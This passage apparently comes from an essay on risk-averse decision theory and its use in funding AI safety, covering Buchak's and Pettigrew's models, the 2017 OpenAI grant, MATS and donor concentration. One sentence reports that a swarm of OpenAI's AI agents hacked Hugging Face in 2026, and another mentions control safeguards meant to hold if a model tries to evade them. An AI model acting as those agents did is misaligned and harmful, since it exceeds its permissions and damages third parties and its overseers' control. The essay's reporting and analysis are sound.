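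If a project changes the background, it matters whether it improves the bad futures or the good ones. Buchak compares three programs that each add 1 unit of expected value. Without them, the world will end up at −100 (after a nuclear war, say), at 0, or at 100 (perhaps by settling other galaxies). A steady program, such as distributing bed nets, adds slightly over 1 unit if the world ends up at 0. "Existential insurance" makes the bad future one percentage point less likely, and an "existential lottery" ticket makes the good future one percentage point more likely.

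Suppose the bad and good futures each have a 5% chance at the start. With r(p) = p², the programs are worth very different amounts:

| Program | Expected gain | Risk-weighted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.91 |
| Steady program | 1 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery | 1 | 0.11 |

When the expected gains are equal, risk-avoidant people always rank the three options in this order, and risk-seeking people rank them in reverse. So neither group ranks the steady program first.

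Ambiguity aversion, a preference for options whose probabilities are known, can favor the steady program. Suppose the insurance might lower the chance of the bad future by anything from zero to two points, so its expected gain is between 0 and 2 units. Someone who gives three quarters of the weight to the most pessimistic estimate and one quarter to the most optimistic values it at 0.5. A lottery ticket with the same ambiguity is also worth 0.5, so this person prefers the steady program, which is worth 1. If they also have r(p) = p², the insurance is worth 0.96 and the steady program 1.00, because the two kinds of caution have opposite effects on the insurance's value and nearly cancel out.

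The case for the steady program depends on whether donors should care about ambiguity in the world's prospects or in their own effect. Greaves and colleagues point out that the risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to think that work against it makes the world's prospects more ambiguous. Such work clearly makes the donor's own effect more ambiguous, but caring about that leads to the same kind of collective defeat as before. For example, two donors might bet on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. One saves lives if the next ball is red, and the other if it is black. Each faces an ambiguous bet, but together they are certain to win exactly once. If they make the same bets on an urn with a known mix, where winning saves slightly fewer lives, the result is certain to be worse.

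### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Buchak's ranking seems to make cautious people natural supporters of work against extinction. Pettigrew argues that it may do the opposite, because a long future full of suffering would be worse than extinction. Pettigrew's model has four possible futures:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 |
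| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness, and the long futures contain ten billion people for a billion years. A donor can make extinction slightly less likely, which makes the other three futures more likely in proportion to their original chances. Pettigrew gives the size of this effect as one in ten thousand in words but 10⁻⁵ in symbols, and only 10⁻⁵ fits the results. With that figure, the donation adds about a billion units of expected value.

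Now let r(p) = p¹·⁵, a moderate level of caution at which the birdwatcher would value an even chance of 100 species or none at about 35. The weight on the happy future falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, while the weight on the miserable one rises from 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The miserable future is still a hundred times less likely than the happy one, but it now gets almost five times the weight. Preventing extinction makes both more likely by the same proportion, so the donation lowers the risk-weighted value of the world by about 9 million units. The donation therefore ranks below doing nothing, and an imaginary charity that works toward a painless end to humanity ranks above both.

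This conclusion applies to donors who are themselves risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of a mountaineer who leads seven others on a rope. Five of the eight would climb a dangerous pitch to reach the summit, and three would turn back. The leader cannot consult the others, and if the leader falls, everyone falls. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone whose choice could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even a risk-neutral donor might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

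Pettigrew does not advise anyone to act on this conclusion. Many readers will think it so unacceptable that one of the premises must be false, perhaps the theory of value or the assumption that only outcomes matter morally. Pettigrew takes no position on which lesson to draw.

### Replies from long series and from respect for others

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that even if moderate risk aversion is permissible, people should usually act as if they were risk-neutral. Suppose a health official can save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain, or take an even chance of saving everyone or no one. Many people would choose the sure 400. But if a hundred officials face independent choices of this kind, always taking the risk has only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always playing safe. All but extraordinarily risk-averse people would want the officials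 to take the risk. The argument also applies to choices that differ from one another, as long as they are independent and none has stakes that swamp the rest.

How long the series must be depends on the gamble. Someone with r(p) = p² who judges a whole series of choices at once must face about 290 independent choices before preferring a 10% chance of 100 to a sure 9 each time. A large grantmaker does face hundreds of choices, so the argument suits hits-based giving well. It is less persuasive for a donor who makes only a few large gifts. Tarsney notes that it is unclear why a long run should matter to people who will never face one. Zhao answers that people should choose the best plan for their whole lives and keep to it, or follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. But Zhao concedes that the lifetime-plan argument gives someone with few choices left no reason to be risk-neutral.

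Zhao also makes an exception for a decision whose stakes are far larger than those of all the others, and a decision about extinction may be one. Adding more donors does not spread the risk, because the value of everyone's work against extinction depends on the same future. If that future is miserable, all of that work turns out badly.

Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, responds to extending the argument from risk-averse donors to everyone. Suppose two people each have 5 units of welfare, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both have the risk function r(p) = p², so each values the flip at 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. Someone who respects their attitudes will therefore leave them alone. But the flip is certain to raise total welfare from 10 to 11, so someone who cares only about the total must choose it. Pettigrew's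 method applies a combined risk function to total welfare, so it also favors the flip. Pettigrew replies that any plausible decision theory will override unanimous preferences in such a case if total welfare is the goal. Mogensen accepts this, but says a method that overrides what everyone wants cannot be justified as respect for their attitudes.

Future people raise a further difficulty. Mogensen argues that someone who might never exist has no level of welfare in some outcomes, so there is no risk-weighted average of their welfare to respect. One could instead work out each person's average assuming a particular population exists, add up these averages, and then apply the risk function across the possible populations. Mogensen objects with an example in which adding a person with a life worth living to one of three possible outcomes, and changing nothing else, lowers the gamble's value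 from 6.67 to 4.55.

These points seriously weaken the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people, but they do not affect a donor who is risk-averse about total welfare and considers only their own attitude to risk. For that donor, the ranking in Pettigrew's model holds whatever the initial chance of extinction, but it depends on the model's other numbers. If the chance of a miserable future is below about one in 25 million, instead of the assumed one in 10 million, preventing extinction is again better than doing nothing. The same is true if the happy future is three times as valuable as Pettigrew assumes, or if the donor is slightly less cautious, with r(p) = p¹·⁴. Pettigrew supports the low chance of misery by pointing to the long rise in human well-being, but we cannot infer from that trend whether the chance is one in 10 million or one in 25 million.

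## How the reasoning has been used to fund AI safety

In 2016 Open Philanthropy decided to spend more senior staff time on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, than on any other cause. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky presented the decision as hits-based giving. He was not confident about how the future would go, but considered it "a risk worth taking."

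He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. By this he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought such AI could cause a global catastrophe through misuse or accident, though he did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely. Few philanthropists were working on the problem. His biggest doubt was whether anyone could do useful work so early, since the technology might be more than a century away. He came to think they could, partly because researchers had already found relevant technical problems and because training more people would help even if the first projects failed.

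The probabilities in these premises multiply. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A large program of work that removes 1% of that danger then has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Only the first number comes from Karnofsky, and it has held up well. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger recalls the original reasoning as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" and says the early bets "have aged really well." Rapid progress in AI supports the forecast behind those bets, but it is much weaker evidence that the grants reduced the danger.

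### The grant to OpenAI

The boldest early bet was on OpenAI, now one of the leading AI developers. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was founded in 2015 and was then still a nonprofit. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

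Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was far larger than its other grants in the field. Open Philanthropy defended the size by saying it would pay a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact." It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

The conflicts of interest were unusually close. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and Karnofsky now works there, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). We know about these ties because Open Philanthropy published them, but it later removed most such disclosures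 from its website under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*.

People in effective altruism still disagree about whether the grant helped. Critics worry that it kept OpenAI going until Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and so sped up the race to build powerful AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI already existed and had other donors. Without the grant, those donors might have given more, or OpenAI might have turned to investors sooner. The benefits are just as hard to establish, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky on its board. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but that makes the grant's effect larger whether it was good or bad.

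The same funder now also pays for some of the scrutiny of OpenAI. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyze the breach, including Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### When the worst case is below zero

In the usual examples of hits-based giving, a failed grant has no effect. If the earlier option with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good also has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its average falls from 10 units to 5, which is clearly worse than the guaranteed 9.

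Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm in AI safety. Publicity about the dangers could lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the whole subject. Pushing lines of research without advice from leading researchers could make people take the field less seriously. Even the direction of an effect could be unclear. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, quotes a 2020 passage in which Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the funder's work on AI governance, asked whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favoring countries with lower safety standards. He was also unsure whether faster AI development would be good or bad.

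Safety research can speed up AI. Berger and Oehlsen count it as a benefit that safer technology is more useful and more acceptable to the public, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might see that as a harm.

Funders guard against mistakes mainly by asking many people for their views. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, deliberately including skeptics, and spoke with 25. It also preferred work that would be useful in many possible futures, such as training researchers. Berger and Oehlsen say they also fund people who disagree with them and with each other. For example, they funded both the group that found AI models could help untrained people develop pathogens and the group that found current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. This makes it less likely that one mistaken theory will guide the whole field,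 but any single grant could still do harm.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a more specific check. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it asked nine outside organizations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. Each organization could give a nonbinding positive or negative opinion, or abstain.

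Coefficient Giving has meanwhile made approval easier. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Staff approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. Speed matters if transformative AI is a few years away, but requiring fewer approvals leaves fewer people to notice a possible harm.

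Having more funders solves only part of this problem. Other funders may see good projects that the largest one missed, but a harmful project can get funded if just one funder misjudges it. If ten funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

### Can funders recognize a hit?

The clearest success in field-building is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. It began as a side project by students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, Berger describes giving the project a small grant of $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people,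 and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so many of its alumni might have found jobs in AI safety anyway, and those jobs do not necessarily reduce risk. (Berger also discloses that his wife works at MATS.) Even so, MATS has become a major source of researchers, though its first grant was less than 1% the size of OpenAI's.

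Berger says many of the most important grantees did not look important at the start. This suggests that the funder could make many small grants and increase the ones that went well, without having to recognize the hits in advance.

Recognizing good research in advance seems to be difficult even for experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose between safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used only judgments that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. On the 92 pairs that remained, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.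 The model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so it might have been doing little better than guessing.

The human figure comes from unusually clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% from guessing.

The accuracy implied by these agreement rates depends on why experts agree. If one proposal in each pair really is better and experts make independent mistakes, 53% agreement means each expert picks the better proposal about 62% of the time, and 77% agreement means about 87%. But if experts share a mistaken assumption, they can agree often and still be wrong, as the reviewers were about Capecchi's gene-targeting project. Nobody carried out the proposals in *TASTE* to see which would have reduced risk, so the results measure shared judgment, not later impact.

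This matters more for large first grants than for small ones. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. The same money would pay for 640 grants the size of the first one to MATS. A proven leader and a field that can already use the money may justify the larger grant, but it relies much more on the funder's judgment before there are results.

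### One large donor and the price of AI shares

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Part of the growth came through Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a $40 million request for technical proposals in 2025. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* to find people to start new AI safety organizations and offer them from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

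The announcement of this expansion gives no expected failure rate like the 90% in Karnofsky's essay. According to the announcement, Coefficient Giving wants to "bet big from the start" when staff have high conviction, and will turn down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Berger's letter describes the overall approach as "spreading our bets" among projects that seem useful in many futures.

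Manifund's figures, which count more of Coefficient Giving's programs, show how it compares with other funders:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
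| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

Coefficient Giving therefore supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and should supply about 54% in 2026. These shares are approximate because some money appears in two rows and several of the 2026 figures are plans. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the program that includes model safety. Coefficient Giving passes on some money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and Moskovitz is separately providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants.

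A donor this large cannot be risk-neutral about money. Suppose again that the good done rises with the square root of a cause's total funding, and that a donor bets a year's giving on a fair coin flip, double or nothing. If the donor gives $10 million, the risk is as bad for the cause as losing about $13,500 for certain. If Coefficient Giving bets $1 billion, it is as bad as losing about $147 million, or 15% of the bet.

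Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that one funder holds "a concentrated share" of the money and asks others to correct that funder's blind spots. It admits, for example, that Coefficient Giving was slow to expand technical safety funding when better AI models made the research more productive. It also estimates that the grants Coefficient Giving recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation makes in the field. One reason is that policy groups are more credible when their money comes from several sources. The estimate is plausible, but it comes from an organization recruiting those donors.

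The new money will depend heavily on AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which develops AI, and Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that they moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. The OpenAI Foundation, which should supply about 13% of the 2026 total, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. Other Anthropic employees have pledged shares that could be worth billions, according to Fortune (2026). Berger told Smith that if OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned, donors could give roughly $40 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be more than twice the total AI safety funding expected in 2026.

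Funding for AI safety would then depend less on one family and more on the share prices of two companies. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) warns that a fall in AI shares would cut the money for scrutinizing AI just as the need for it grew. That could happen if shares fell after a serious accident. But if they fell because progress had stalled, the work would be less urgent. And if they rose sharply because AI had become much more powerful, money would arrive when the danger was greatest. The link between funding and AI share prices could therefore sometimes be useful for AI safety, unlike for most causes.

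It could also influence which work gets funded. The head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund the group. Transformer, which reports the accusation, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Some organizations have rules against such conflicts. METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Since October 2026, Coefficient Giving's policy has been to donate its shares in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

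### Insurance, and an ordinary cost-benefit case

Most AI safety work resembles Buchak's existential insurance. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says the "vast majority" of its AI funding still aims at preventing catastrophes. Redwood Research, for instance, develops safeguards meant to work even if an AI model tries to get around them. Coefficient Giving's support for using AI to design vaccines is closer to a lottery ticket, because it tries to make a good future better. The OpenAI grant had elements of both, since OpenAI wanted both to make AI safe and to spread its benefits.

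In Pettigrew's model, a long, miserable future is worse than extinction, which complicates this comparison. Some AI safety work directly aims to prevent such futures. Berger and Oehlsen worry that authoritarian governments could use AI surveillance and propaganda to make their power permanent. Work to prevent that would be insurance in Pettigrew's model too.

Funders also defend the work without relying on tiny probabilities. Berger and Oehlsen argue that companies have weak commercial reasons to pay for safety, even though it matters enormously to everyone else. Philanthropy often addresses market failures of this kind. *Project Tailwind* compares the institutions it wants to fund with aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Coefficient Giving also cites evidence of nearer dangers, including a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the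 yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain tests. Within months, leading models had some of those abilities.

American regulators accept costs of roughly $10 million for each death prevented. By that standard, the $1.85 billion that funders expect to spend in 2026 would break even if it prevented only 185 deaths on average. A reduction of about one in 100,000 in the chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people would achieve this.

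Charitable donors face a much stricter standard. If proven health programs prevent a death for about $5,000, the same money could prevent 370,000 deaths. To match that, AI safety work would have to lower the chance of such a pandemic by almost two percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, lowering its chance by about one in 22,000 would be enough, even without counting future generations. So ordinary cost-benefit reasoning easily supports spending on AI safety, but preferring it to bed nets probably requires a real chance of something far worse than a pandemic. The required probabilities also look smaller for each donor than for the field. For example, a $10 million grant would break even by lowering the chance of extinction by one in four million.
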